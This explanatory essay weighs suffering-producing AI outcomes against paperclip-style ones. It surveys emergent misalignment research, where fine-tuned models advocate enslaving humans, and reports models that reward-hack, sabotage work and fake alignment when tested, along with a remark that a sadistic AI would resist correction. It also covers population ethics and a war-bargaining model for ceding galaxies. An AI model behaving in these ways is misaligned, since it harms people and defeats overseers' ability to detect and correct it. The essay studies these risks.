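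For someone who cares only about suffering, the upside is much smaller. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain about 10⁻⁶ of the maximum possible suffering. An AI that works as intended to oppose suffering can at best reduce that to zero. If the sign of its goal flips, it creates as much suffering as possible, which is 1 on this scale. With a probability *p* of a flip, the expected amount of suffering is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, compared with 10⁻⁶ if nobody had given the AI this goal. Giving the AI this goal therefore increases expected suffering if *p* is greater than one in a million.

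The calculation is different for goals that aim to create something rare. Most possible futures contain very few paperclips, so an AI that was supposed to maximize paperclips but minimizes them instead destroys almost nothing of value to someone who wants paperclips. Happiness may be similar for someone who doesn't mind suffering, but most people care about both happiness and suffering. Suppose an aligned AI makes each galaxy worth +1, a reversed one makes it worth −1,000, and the alternative is a paperclip maximizer that makes it worth 0. Aiming at human values is then the better gamble if the chance of a reversal is below about one in a thousand, ignoring other kinds of failure. This condition is much easier to satisfy than one in a million, but only because the assumed numbers are different, and all of them are guesses.

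Tomasik calls his calculation simplistic. He suspects that concern about suffering is quite positive among people who can research these questions, but he is less sure whether anyone should try to write that concern into an AI. He also doubts that near misses are worse overall than other outcomes. His curve leaves out every other source of suffering, such as the simulations a paperclip maximizer might run. An AI that builds misconfigured minds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agonies, like being eaten alive. And an AI that misunderstands sentience might create much less of it than a fully aligned one would. But SignFlip and more realistic scenarios close to it might be terrible enough to outweigh all of this, even if they are very unlikely. Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

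The curve does suggest something about the rival in a negotiation. If the human side has a superintelligence that acts on human values, then someone has already solved alignment, or got very lucky. A rival built on Earth at about the same time probably came from people who knew many of the same techniques and had similar aims. A near miss is therefore more likely than it would be in a world where nobody knew how to point an AI at anything. (None of this applies to a rival built by aliens.)

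### Sadism and spite

An AI could also be cruel because its makers were cruel. Gloor lists outcomes in which the builders get exactly the AI they wanted, but what they wanted was bad. Religious fundamentalists might build an AI to punish sinners. More liberal builders might have theirs give every living person a galaxy to do whatever they like in. Most of those galaxies would be fine, but the ones owned by people who enjoy hurting others would be horrible. Tomasik thinks basic human instincts would probably stop people from wanting as much suffering as is physically possible, but points out that many religious believers have long regarded eternal torture as just.

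Sadism here means an intrinsic preference for more suffering. It can be conditional, and it needn't involve pleasure. For example, an AI that wants wrongdoers to suffer because they deserve it is sadistic towards wrongdoers. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as a terminal preference for frustrating other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. A spiteful AI might be satisfied with destroying a paperclip maximizer's paperclips, which hurts nobody if the maximizer has no feelings. But a rival that was spiteful towards humans would have a reason to fill its galaxies with the things humans most object to, including suffering.

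The same work considers four ways in which machine learning might select for spite. There is little experimental evidence so far. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions unpublished research on whether AIs become spiteful if they learn to play constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss. This might happen because wanting to win and wanting the opponent to lose lead to the same moves in such a game, so the trainer can't tell from the score which of the two the AI has learned.

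*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* rates efforts to reduce spite as only moderately more likely to help than to harm. One worry is that misaligned AIs would offer worse deals to an aligned AI that they saw as less spiteful.

### Emergent misalignment

There is much more evidence that language models can pick up malicious behavior in general. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took models that had already learned to be helpful and harmless, and trained them further on code with security holes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with vulnerable code. The models then started behaving badly in conversations unrelated to code, and even advocated enslaving humans. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in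 OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. It didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the user had an educational reason to ask for it. So the effect depended on what giving someone insecure code implied about the assistant, as well as on the code itself.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice about the same subjects stayed aligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than ridiculous advice. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score and no examples of bad answers. Some of these models mentioned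 a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained each of four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Another model classified between 17 and 35 percent of the answers as misaligned, compared with at most 0.4 percent for models trained on good advice from the same fields.

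Later work found that the effect is common but varies in strength. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made models less aligned in all four families it tested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the original finding on GPT-4o, where deception increased by 23 percentage points, and also tested models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more. This fits the idea that a model closer to human values has more to reverse, though it may only mean that an already bad model has less room to get worse.

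Evidence is mixed on whether reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a high score without doing the task properly, leads to broader misalignment. Puri and Prakash recount that one group trained a model from a production pipeline on real coding environments, and after the model learned to cheat, it also sabotaged work and pretended to be aligned. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found basically no misalignment beyond the cheating when models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

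### Where the malice comes from

The most popular explanation is that language models learn to imitate many characters from human writing, some of them nasty, and that narrow training can make a model act like one of the nasty ones. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the ordinary AI assistant as one such character, which later training selects and refines. A character that gives dangerous medical advice would probably also give bad financial advice and want to harm humanity.

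Wang and colleagues found support for this inside GPT-4o. They broke the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that grew stronger after the bad training. They called the most important one the "toxic persona" because it was active in text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Several other features were related to sarcasm. Vetter and colleagues made one model give misaligned answers 62 percent of the time by strengthening a single feature. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated such features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training models on these human-written documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same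 material did. Villains in fiction may therefore supply the character, but the model seems to need something more to adopt it, perhaps the question-and-answer format.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They used the model's internal activity before the bad training to measure how similar each test question was to the training data. The more similar the question, the more evil the answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from the training data and evil. Models simply told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Converting the training data from advice to code, or the reverse, roughly halved the rate of misalignment even though the content stayed the same. On this account, a model becomes more malicious on questions close to its training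 data than on distant ones, which is less alarming than a complete change of character.

The Center on Long-Term Risk contributed to the original experiments and now studies personas because of their relevance to suffering. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* loosely defines a persona as a collection of correlated tendencies, and argues that if AIs end up misaligned, it is better for them to be indifferent to us than malicious. *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) makes the case for this work at greater length and describes it as a bet that the first powerful AIs will resemble today's. If a future AI were a perfectly rational maximizer, its behavior would follow from its utility function, beliefs and decision theory, and its persona might not matter. A future AI's character might also be too alien for human psychology to help us understand it.

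### What a malicious answer can tell us

These experiments make it harder to assume that a misaligned AI will have goals as arbitrary as paperclips. Models trained on human text contain something like a malicious character, and developers can bring it out by accident with a few thousand bad examples and may not notice. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations looked aligned on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the coding tasks from their training.

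A model that behaves this way is still very different from a superintelligence that wants suffering. Saying that it would enslave humanity doesn't show that it has that goal, and the same model gives acceptable answers to the same questions most of the time. An agent with a settled goal would be more consistent, or more careful about what it said. The change is also shallow. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of the misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. An AI that wanted people to suffer, and understood that its developers were about to change that goal, would have a reason to resist.

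The training is also unusual. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) notes that some researchers object to training on only one narrow kind of data because it poorly represents the full training of a real model. They recommend mixing in benign data.

The tests also don't separate sadism from other vices. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows an intention to harm or control humans, or promotes something illegal or unethical. Most of the features that Vetter and colleagues found to cause misalignment involved power and control. An AI that wants power might use its galaxies for something pointless, and we can't tell what it would do with those galaxies from its answer to a question about quick ways to make money.

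So the evidence makes human-like malice in a superintelligence more plausible than it was when the paperclip maximizer was the only model of a misaligned superintelligence, but it doesn't support any particular probability. The probability depends heavily on whether the traits of a language model's characters survive the training that turns it into a far more capable agent.

### Would an almost aligned AI do mostly good?

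An AI that almost shares human values could go wrong, but it might also produce a future that humans would almost fully endorse. Whether this is likely depends partly on value fragility, the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them optimizes very hard will be worth little to the other. If this is true, getting close to human values neither helps nor hurts much, because the resulting future would be worth about as little to humans as one full of paperclips.

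People who doubt the claim can point out that paperclips are a misleading example, because a paperclip maximizer's values have nothing in common with ours. An AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has a slightly odd idea of harmlessness, would do what we want in most ordinary situations. Its actions might diverge badly from what we want only if it took that idea to the extreme. It isn't obvious that a superintelligence must do this. It might have several goals that limit each other, or it might get nearly everything it wants from a small amount of resources and have little use for more galaxies.

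An almost aligned AI might also be kind, meaning that it gives some weight to how things go by other agents' standards. This kindness would correct for many other errors. If the AI in MisconfiguredMinds cared what its depressed creatures thought of their lives, it would presumably notice that they were unhappy and fix them.

The usual reply is that a superintelligence with control of many galaxies will look for the best way to fulfil its goal, and that small differences between goals matter most in that search. Two definitions of happiness can agree about every person who has ever lived and still disagree completely about which of all possible minds is the happiest. Several AIs with different values may not help, since we could end up with a universe divided between paperclips, staples and thumbtacks. The claim that value is fragile is still mostly an intuition, because nobody has worked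 out in detail how hard an AI would have to optimize, or how different its values would have to be, before most of the value disappeared.

Near misses could be bad on average even if most of them turned out well. Suppose that 60 percent make a galaxy worth +0.3, 39 percent make it worth 0, and 1 percent are something like SignFlip. If that 1 percent make a galaxy worth −10, the average is 0.18 − 0.10 = +0.08, and an unknown near miss is better than a paperclip maximizer. If they make it worth −30, the average is 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12, and we should prefer the paperclips. The optimists about almost aligned AI and Yudkowsky's rule could therefore both be right, because the optimists are mostly arguing about the 60 percent and the rule is about the 1 percent.

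## Is losing a possible good as serious as creating something bad?

A superintelligence that maximizes paperclips would waste a galaxy ceded to it, while one that values suffering would use the galaxy to create more suffering. If we score both outcomes on a single scale, we assume that for any amount of misery, some amount of lost happiness would be equally serious, and many philosophers deny this.

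The disvalue ratio, *c*, is the harm a rival does with one unit of resources divided by the good the human side would do with it. For a paperclip maximizer, *c* is 0. If a rival's galaxies are worth −3 each and human ones are worth +1, *c* is 3. Ceding *n* galaxies reduces total value by *n*(1 + *c*), where *n* is the lost good and *nc* is the added harm.

*c* depends on both facts and values. Suppose a rival produces *q* times as much suffering with a galaxy as the human side would produce happiness, and someone gives suffering *w* times as much weight as happiness. Then *c* = *w* × *q*. People can therefore disagree about *c* either because their values differ or because they expect different things from the rival. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* mentions one factual reason *c* might be large, which is that some bad things may take far fewer resources to make than the good things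 that would compensate for them.

### If waste and harm differ only in amount

Total utilitarians judge a future by its total happiness minus its total suffering. If they weigh the two equally, *w* is 1, and failing to create a happy life is as serious as creating an equally miserable one. As Sotala and Gloor put it, a future with 10²⁰ happy lives is then as good as one with 10²⁰ miserable lives is bad.

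Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) shows how large a mere loss can be on this view. He estimates that computers powered by a single star could run 10²⁵ human minds at once. The supercluster of galaxies that includes ours has about 10¹³ stars, so each century of delay in settling it means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. Even if people have to be biological, the loss is about 10¹⁴ lives per second.

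Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of catastrophe matters more than hurrying. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small fraction of what is possible, while a catastrophe could lose everything. He calculates that reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, permanently ceding 1 percent of the reachable stars to a paperclip maximizer is about as bad as that delay.

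So a total utilitarian can prefer a deal with a maker of suffering to a deal with a paperclip maximizer. Suppose the human side has 100 galaxies and must cede either 60 to a paperclip maximizer or 10 to a rival with *c* = 3. The first deal loses the value of 60 galaxies, and the second loses the equivalent of 10 × (1 + 3) = 40. If each galaxy could support 10³⁶ happy people, the first deal loses 6 × 10³⁷ of them. The second loses 10³⁷ and adds enough misery to offset the happiness of another 3 × 10³⁷. The second deal is better by the equivalent of 2 × 10³⁷ happy people, even though it is the only one that creates suffering. The paperclip deal is better only if *c* is above 5.

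This result is sensitive to how well the human side would use its galaxies. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5 to 10 percent of what it could be. Suppose the human side gets 0.1 from a galaxy that could have yielded 1, and an efficient torturer gets −1 from it. Then *c* is 10 even for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally. Ceding 60 galaxies to the paperclip maximizer now costs 6, and ceding 10 to the torturer costs 1 + 10 = 11. Waste matters less if we would have wasted much of the galaxy ourselves. (A superintelligence that acts on human values would presumably do better than 10 percent, though.)

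### The procreation asymmetry

Many people would take the paperclip deal at any value of *c*, perhaps because they think that nobody is worse off for never having existed.

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, argued that even utilitarians can hold this view. He read "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" as the claim that everyone should be as happy as possible, although it sounds like an instruction to increase the number of people too. In logical form, his reading is "if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible". An empty galaxy satisfies this principle, but a galaxy of miserable people doesn't. He later wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

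Philosophers now call this the procreation asymmetry, a label that comes from Jeff McMahan. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, distinguishes two versions. In the normative version, we have a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be worth living. In the evaluative version, a miserable life makes the world worse, but an additional happy life doesn't make it better.

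The asymmetry fits how people usually think. When we decide whether to make a road safer, we count the people whose lives we would save but not the descendants they would have, although the descendants' total wellbeing would be much greater. Frick also quotes the philosopher John Broome, who still found the intuition attractive after almost fifteen years of arguing against it.

If the asymmetry is right, waste and harm differ in kind. Filling a galaxy with paperclips has no victims in itself, because the people who would have lived there never exist to miss out on anything. If a rival fills it with tormented minds, each of those minds has a life that is bad for it.

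Frick shows why this can't be turned into a rule that an act is wrong only if it is bad for someone who actually lives at some time. Suppose the human side must sign one of two treaties. Under the first, a rival creates J, who lives in agony for 25 years. Under the second, it creates K, who lives in agony for 50. The first treaty is clearly less bad. But if the human side signs it, only J ever exists, so only J's interests count, and the rule implies that the human side should have signed the second. If it signs the second, only K's interests count, and the rule implies that it should have signed the first.

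### Frick's explanation

Frick compares creating people to making promises. Being unable to keep a promise is a reason not to make it, but being able to keep it is not a reason to make it. You have a reason to keep a promise only if you have made it to someone, and Frick thinks our reasons to give people good lives likewise depend on those people existing.

He states the requirement as a reason to make a whole conditional true:

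If I create someone, I give them a life worth living.

I can meet the requirement either by creating a person and giving them a good life or by creating nobody, and it gives me no reason to prefer one over the other. But if any life I could create would be miserable, I can meet it only by creating nobody, so I have a reason not to create anyone. Both halves of the asymmetry therefore follow from the same requirement.

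The argument is that wellbeing matters because people matter, not the other way round. People matter because of certain properties, such as being able to have reasons and choose ends, and someone who never exists has no properties. On this view, we can regret that a person lacks happiness, but we have nothing to regret if a happy person is never created.

Ceding galaxies can still be bad on this account. Frick agrees that we should make people better off if they will exist anyway. A pregnant woman who could make her child very happy instead of moderately happy, through a simple procedure with no drawbacks, has a strong reason to do so. Similarly, if people already alive would use a ceded galaxy to live longer or better, losing it makes them worse off. But that loss may be small. If the human side cedes 60 of its 100 galaxies, the remaining 40, at 10¹¹ stars each, still provide about 500 stars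 for each of 8 billion people.

### Objections to the asymmetry

McMahan doubts that the asymmetry can be justified. McMahan (2013), in *Causing people to exist and saving people's lives*, argues that giving someone a life worth living is a noncomparative benefit, meaning that it is good for them even though not existing would not have been worse for them. This is awkward for defenders of the asymmetry because they need the parallel claim about harm. A miserable life isn't worse for its owner than some other life they could have had, so the objection to creating it seems to be that it is noncomparatively bad. If noncomparative harms give us reasons, it is hard to see why noncomparative benefits shouldn't. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, had already argued that the asymmetry relies on an ad hoc claim about how good and bad states have value.

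Frick replies that all reasons to benefit someone are conditional on their existence. Critics question whether this explains anything. *Against conditional beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two kinds of reason. It says we can care about people for their own sakes, and not as containers for happiness, without accepting that our reasons to benefit them apply only if they exist. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, think his account is more plausible than earlier ones but relies on a further asymmetry that it leaves unexplained. Frick acknowledges part of this. In his account, failing a moral standard is a reason to avoid an outcome, but meeting one is no reason to seek it. He says it would beg the question to assume this without a separate argument that we have no reason to create happy people.

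Others try to explain the asymmetry by what is good or bad for a person. *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* (2020) explores the idea that a bad life is worse for someone than not existing, but a good life isn't better for them than not existing. *The sequence argument against the procreation asymmetry* rejects the asymmetry and argues that making happy people is good. The asymmetry may have to stand as a basic intuition, but that doesn't rule it out, since the total utilitarian's symmetry is a basic assumption too.

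Putting the asymmetry into numbers raises a more technical problem. Suppose one galaxy is full of paperclips, a second is full of moderately happy people, and a third is full of different people who are very happy. If adding happy people is neutral, the second and third galaxies are each as good as the first, and therefore as good as each other. But almost everyone thinks that if we are going to fill a galaxy with people, it is better to fill it with very happy ones.

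So we can't just give every happy galaxy a score of 0. Frick avoids the contradiction by rejecting a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that whether one outcome is better than another doesn't depend on which other outcomes are available. The value of a ceded galaxy may then depend on which other options were available. Sotala and Gloor quote the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who says it is remarkably difficult to find any acceptable ranking of outcomes that captures this sort of neutrality.

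The asymmetry could also make the human side's own galaxies look bad. Suppose a human galaxy has a million miserable people and 10³⁶ happy ones. If the million count against it and nobody counts in its favor, it is worse than a galaxy of paperclips, and the human side should hand over everything. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, tries to avoid this by distinguishing between reasons that require and reasons that permit. The suffering in a life can require us not to create that life, while the happiness in it can't require us to create it but can make creating it permissible despite some suffering. The human side is then permitted to settle its galaxies, but it also does nothing wrong if it lets the paperclip maximizer have them.

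Defenders of the asymmetry also disagree about extinction. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) describes a position on which human extinction, other things being equal, makes things neither better nor worse, and what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or will exist. Frick argues that the asymmetry is compatible with caring about humanity's long-term survival. But humanity can survive in one galaxy, so caring about its survival gives little reason to mind losing the other 99.

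### Suffering-focused views

Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Some do this directly by setting *w* above 1. Prioritarians, who think helping people matters more the worse off they are, reach a similar result because tormented minds are about as badly off as anyone can be.

Other views in this family give no weight to creating happiness. Sotala and Gloor describe a view with roots in Buddhism and Epicureanism, on which happiness is the absence of suffering and pleasure is good because it distracts us from cravings and discomforts. An empty galaxy has no cravings to relieve, so filling it with happy people would achieve nothing. Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* presents a related view, that ethics is about solving problems. On this view, creating something good in one place doesn't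 cancel a problem somewhere else, and failing to create it harms no one.

On lexical views, happiness can have value, but no amount of it can make up for the worst suffering. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) shows that a surprisingly strong view of this kind follows from premises that many people accept. The first premise is that some number of tortured lives, say 10 billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that however many wonderful lives we add to the world, we make it worse if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if only just.

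Suppose one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 slightly bad lives. Then two would be no worse than 2,000, and 10 billion would be no worse than 10 trillion, which contradicts the first premise. The same happens with any number in place of 1,000, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad ones. By the second premise, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh all the wonderful lives in 100 galaxies. One tortured life is worse than that many slightly bad lives, so it outweighs all those wonderful lives too.

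The proof also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people who are the same in both outcomes don't affect which is better. Mogensen finds the first assumption easiest to give up, but dropping it still leaves a weaker conclusion, that some fixed number of tortured lives is enough to outweigh any amount of happiness. That number might be 10 billion, which is small compared with the 10²⁸ expected future people in an estimate he cites.

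The main reason to resist this conclusion is that it implies it could be better if nobody ever lived again. If each of 10²⁸ people had a one-in-a-trillion chance of a tortured life, we should expect 10¹⁶ such lives, which would be enough to outweigh all the good ones. We could avoid this implication by rejecting the first premise and accepting that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than 10 billion tortured ones. We could instead reject the second premise and hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them. Rejecting the first premise may be easier to accept than it sounds, since few of us have trustworthy intuitions about numbers of people that large.

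Supporters of lexical views sometimes appeal to Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Many readers sympathize with the citizens who walk away. But Mogensen points out that leaving does nothing for the child, and thinks these readers are reacting to complicity in a wrong, not to the total value of the city. He imagines a different case, in which the child lives in a distant country and Omelas doesn't depend on the child's misery but could relieve it only by destroying itself. He doesn't have the same reaction to that case.

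### When more good stops helping

On the views discussed so far, if happy galaxies have any value, twice as many have twice the value. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) also consider bounded views, on which there is a limit to how good things can get. A limit on the value of the whole universe changes little in practice. The universe is probably so large, and has so many other civilizations, that anything we do is a tiny part of the total, and over such a small range value still grows roughly in proportion to resources. A limit on the difference humanity can make has much larger effects, which depend on how we weigh good and bad things together.

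Let *g* be the amount of good, *b* the amount of bad, and *v* a function that levels off as the good increases. The future's value is *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*b*) if we count good and bad separately, and *v*(*g* − *b*) if we count them jointly.

For example, we could measure good in happy star systems and give an amount *g* the value *v*(*g*) = *g*/(1 + *g*), with an equal amount of bad valued at −*v*(*g*). One happy star system then has a value of 0.5, and no amount of good can reach 1. If the human side cedes 99 of its 100 galaxies to a paperclip maximizer, it keeps 10¹¹ star systems, and the value of its future is below 1 by only about one part in 10¹¹. If it instead cedes a single star system to a rival that makes it as bad as a human one would be good, separate counting gives a total of about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, a far larger drop than from losing the 99 galaxies.

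Moorhouse and MacAskill get the same result for a civilization spread across 10²² stars. If a utopia around one star would have at least half of the best possible value, using one part in 10²² of the civilization's resources for something bad is enough to lose more than half of that value.

Joint counting gives a very different answer. If the human side cedes 10 galaxies to a rival with *c* = 3, subtracting 30 galaxies of bad from the remaining 90 of good leaves 60, so the value is again almost 1. But if *c* is 9, the good and bad cancel and the value is 0. Adding one happy star system would then raise it to 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this strange, because such a tiny change shouldn't take a future from no better than extinction to mostly great.

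They think it is more natural to count good and bad separately, and that there should be no limit to how bad things can get. If badness had a limit like the one on goodness in my example, 10 galaxies of torment would already be close to it, and another 10 would hardly matter. Without such a limit, the first 10 galaxies could outweigh all the good the human side ever does.

### What each view implies for *c*

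The table assumes a rival that would produce as much misery with a galaxy as the human side would produce happiness, so *q* is 1. Any differences in *c* therefore come from values alone.

| View | Cost of ceding a galaxy to a paperclip maximizer | *c* for the maker of misery |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism, equal weights | All the happiness it would have held | 1 |
| Suffering counts five times as much | All the happiness it would have held | 5 |
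| Weak asymmetry: creating happy people counts a tenth as much | A tenth of that happiness | 10 |
| Strict asymmetry | Only what people who exist anyway would lose | Very large, or undefined if they lose nothing |
| Lexical view | All the happiness it would have held | Infinite if the misery includes torture |
| Bounded, counted separately | Almost nothing if many galaxies remain | Depends on how much good and bad there already is |
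| Bounded, counted jointly | Almost nothing while good far exceeds bad | 1 |

Under the strict asymmetry, *c* can be undefined because it divides the harm by a good of zero. The harm is still finite, so we can compare two harmful rivals by how much misery they would create. With separate counting, *c* varies. For a human side with 90 happy galaxies in the example above, another happy star system adds almost nothing, and *c* for the first small amount of misery is around 10²⁶.

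Someone unsure which view is right might average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three equally likely views, all of which score the best feasible future at 1 and extinction at 0. Two score the worst feasible future at −1, and the third, which has no lower limit, scores it at −10,000. The average score for the worst future is about −3,334, so the third view almost entirely determines the result. But giving the best future the same score on every view is arbitrary. Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare a cautious option that will probably lead to a modest utopia with a gamble that has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future and a 10 percent chance of a dystopia. Averaging on this scale strongly favors the cautious option, while another way of putting the views on a common scale strongly favors the gamble.

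## How much does each kind of goal change what a deal is worth?

The disvalue ratio *c* determines how much the human side loses with each galaxy it cedes, but not how many galaxies the rival will insist on. In the earlier example with 100 galaxies, the human side ceded 10 to avoid a war that each side had an even chance of winning. A rival with those odds would be unlikely to settle for 10. To work out what it would settle for, we need a model of bargaining in which either side can fight instead of making a deal.

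The standard model comes from political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) tries to explain why wars keep happening even though both sides lose something by fighting. If two states know that a war would use up resources on both sides, they could agree on roughly what each would get from the war on average, and keep what they would have spent on fighting. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. If they can't agree, each pays $20 to fight for a 50 percent chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range, which runs from $30 to $70. It is $40 wide because the fight would cost them $40 in total.

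Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. There is a true probability that one side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side likes gambling for its own sake. The sides can divide the prize as finely as they want, which is easier with money than with the throne of Spain.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a version in which war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize and the winner takes the rest. This version suits galaxies better.

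### Adding harm to the model

The states in Fearon's and Powell's models care only about what they get, but the human side also cares about what the rival does with its share. The extension below isn't Fearon's or Powell's, and its numbers are only illustrative.

Let total resources be 1. War destroys a fraction *d*, and the human side wins with probability *p*. The rival values only its own share, and a share twice as large is worth twice as much to it. To the human side, a unit of resources is worth 1 if the human side uses it and −*c* if the rival does.

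If the rival fights, it has a probability of 1 − *p* of getting 1 − *d*. It therefore accepts no less than

(1 − *d*)(1 − *p*).

For the human side, the war is worth (1 − *d*)*p* − (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*c*. If it cedes a share *y* instead, it keeps 1 − *y* and the rival does *cy* of harm, for a total of 1 − (1 + *c*)*y*. The deal is at least as good as war if *y* is no more than

[1 − (1 − *d*)*p* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*c*] / (1 + *c*).

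When we subtract the rival's minimum from this maximum, most of the terms cancel. The bargaining range has a width of

*d* / (1 + *c*).

Suppose war destroys a fifth of everything (*d* = 0.2) and the human side has a 60 percent chance of winning (*p* = 0.6). The rival's minimum is then 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, whatever it wants the resources for. The most the human side would cede depends on *c*.

| Rival | *c* | Human maximum | Width of range | Value of war to humans | Value of ceding 0.32 |
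|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as valuable as humans | −0.5 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Paperclip maximizer | 0 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Harmful | 1 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| More harmful | 3 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.48 | −0.28 |
| Very harmful | 9 | 0.34 | 0.02 | −2.40 | −2.20 |

The human side could give a paperclip maximizer slightly more than half the universe and still do better than by fighting. With a *c* of 9, it can offer only 0.02 more than the rival's minimum.

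### Why a deal survives any finite *c*

In this model, fighting is never better than a deal, however harmful the rival's goals are, as long as *c* is finite and war destroys something. Ceding 0.32 gives the rival for certain what war would give it on average, so the expected harm is 0.32*c* either way. The human side keeps 0.68 under the deal but would keep only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 on average in a war. The last two columns of the table therefore always differ by 0.2, the amount war would destroy. As Powell explains, if the side receiving the concession does no better than it would in a war, the side making the concession gets everything that peace saves.

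Even the best possible deal can still be worse than an empty universe. If *c* is 3, its total value is −0.28. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, distinguishes what a party would get if bargaining failed from what it would have had if the parties had never met. Bargaining guarantees only the former. With no rival, the human side would have had 1, and every deal in the table leaves it with less.

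The model doesn't determine which deal in the range the two sides will choose. One well-known solution, Nash's, picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement. Here that division is the middle of the range, so a paperclip maximizer gets 0.42 and a rival with a *c* of 9 gets 0.33. The human side gains 0.1 over war in both cases, but the rival's gain falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A rival that does more harm gets less because each extra unit it receives harms the human side more. But if the rival can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can demand the most the human side would accept, leaving the human side with no gain over war.

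Another answer is to divide everything according to the odds of victory, as the AIs do in Scott Alexander's story about paperclips and thumbtacks. Tomasik also suggests a bargain somewhere near those odds. In the present example the rival would get 0.40, which is acceptable if *c* is 0 or 1 but more than the human side should cede if *c* is 3. In general, the human side prefers this split to war only if *c* is below *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 1.5 here. War amounts to the same gamble with a fifth of the prize missing. Losing that fifth makes the human side worse off if the gamble is good on average, but better off if the rival might do so much harm by winning that the gamble is bad on average.

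### Small errors matter more when *c* is high

When the bargaining range is narrow, a small misjudgment can prevent a deal. Suppose the rival is overconfident and thinks the human side has a 50 percent chance of winning, not 60. It then insists on 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The human side can still make a deal if *c* is 0 or 1, but not if *c* is 3 or 9. With these numbers, a deal with a paperclip maximizer (*c* = 0) is still possible if the rival underestimates the human side's chances by less than 25 percentage points. If *c* is 9, an error of 2.5 points is enough to cause a war.

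Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of the odds, so any disagreement between them must come from information that one has and the other lacks. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about a 50% chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it. Two superintelligences could disagree for the same reason, since one with a secret weapon would have the same trouble convincing the other of its strength.

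In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein adds reasons to expect disagreement between humans and AIs of roughly human ability. A war between them would have no precedent, AI capabilities are hard to measure, and each side may analyze evidence very differently. Two superintelligences could presumably measure each other's capabilities better than humans can, but a war between them would have no precedent either.

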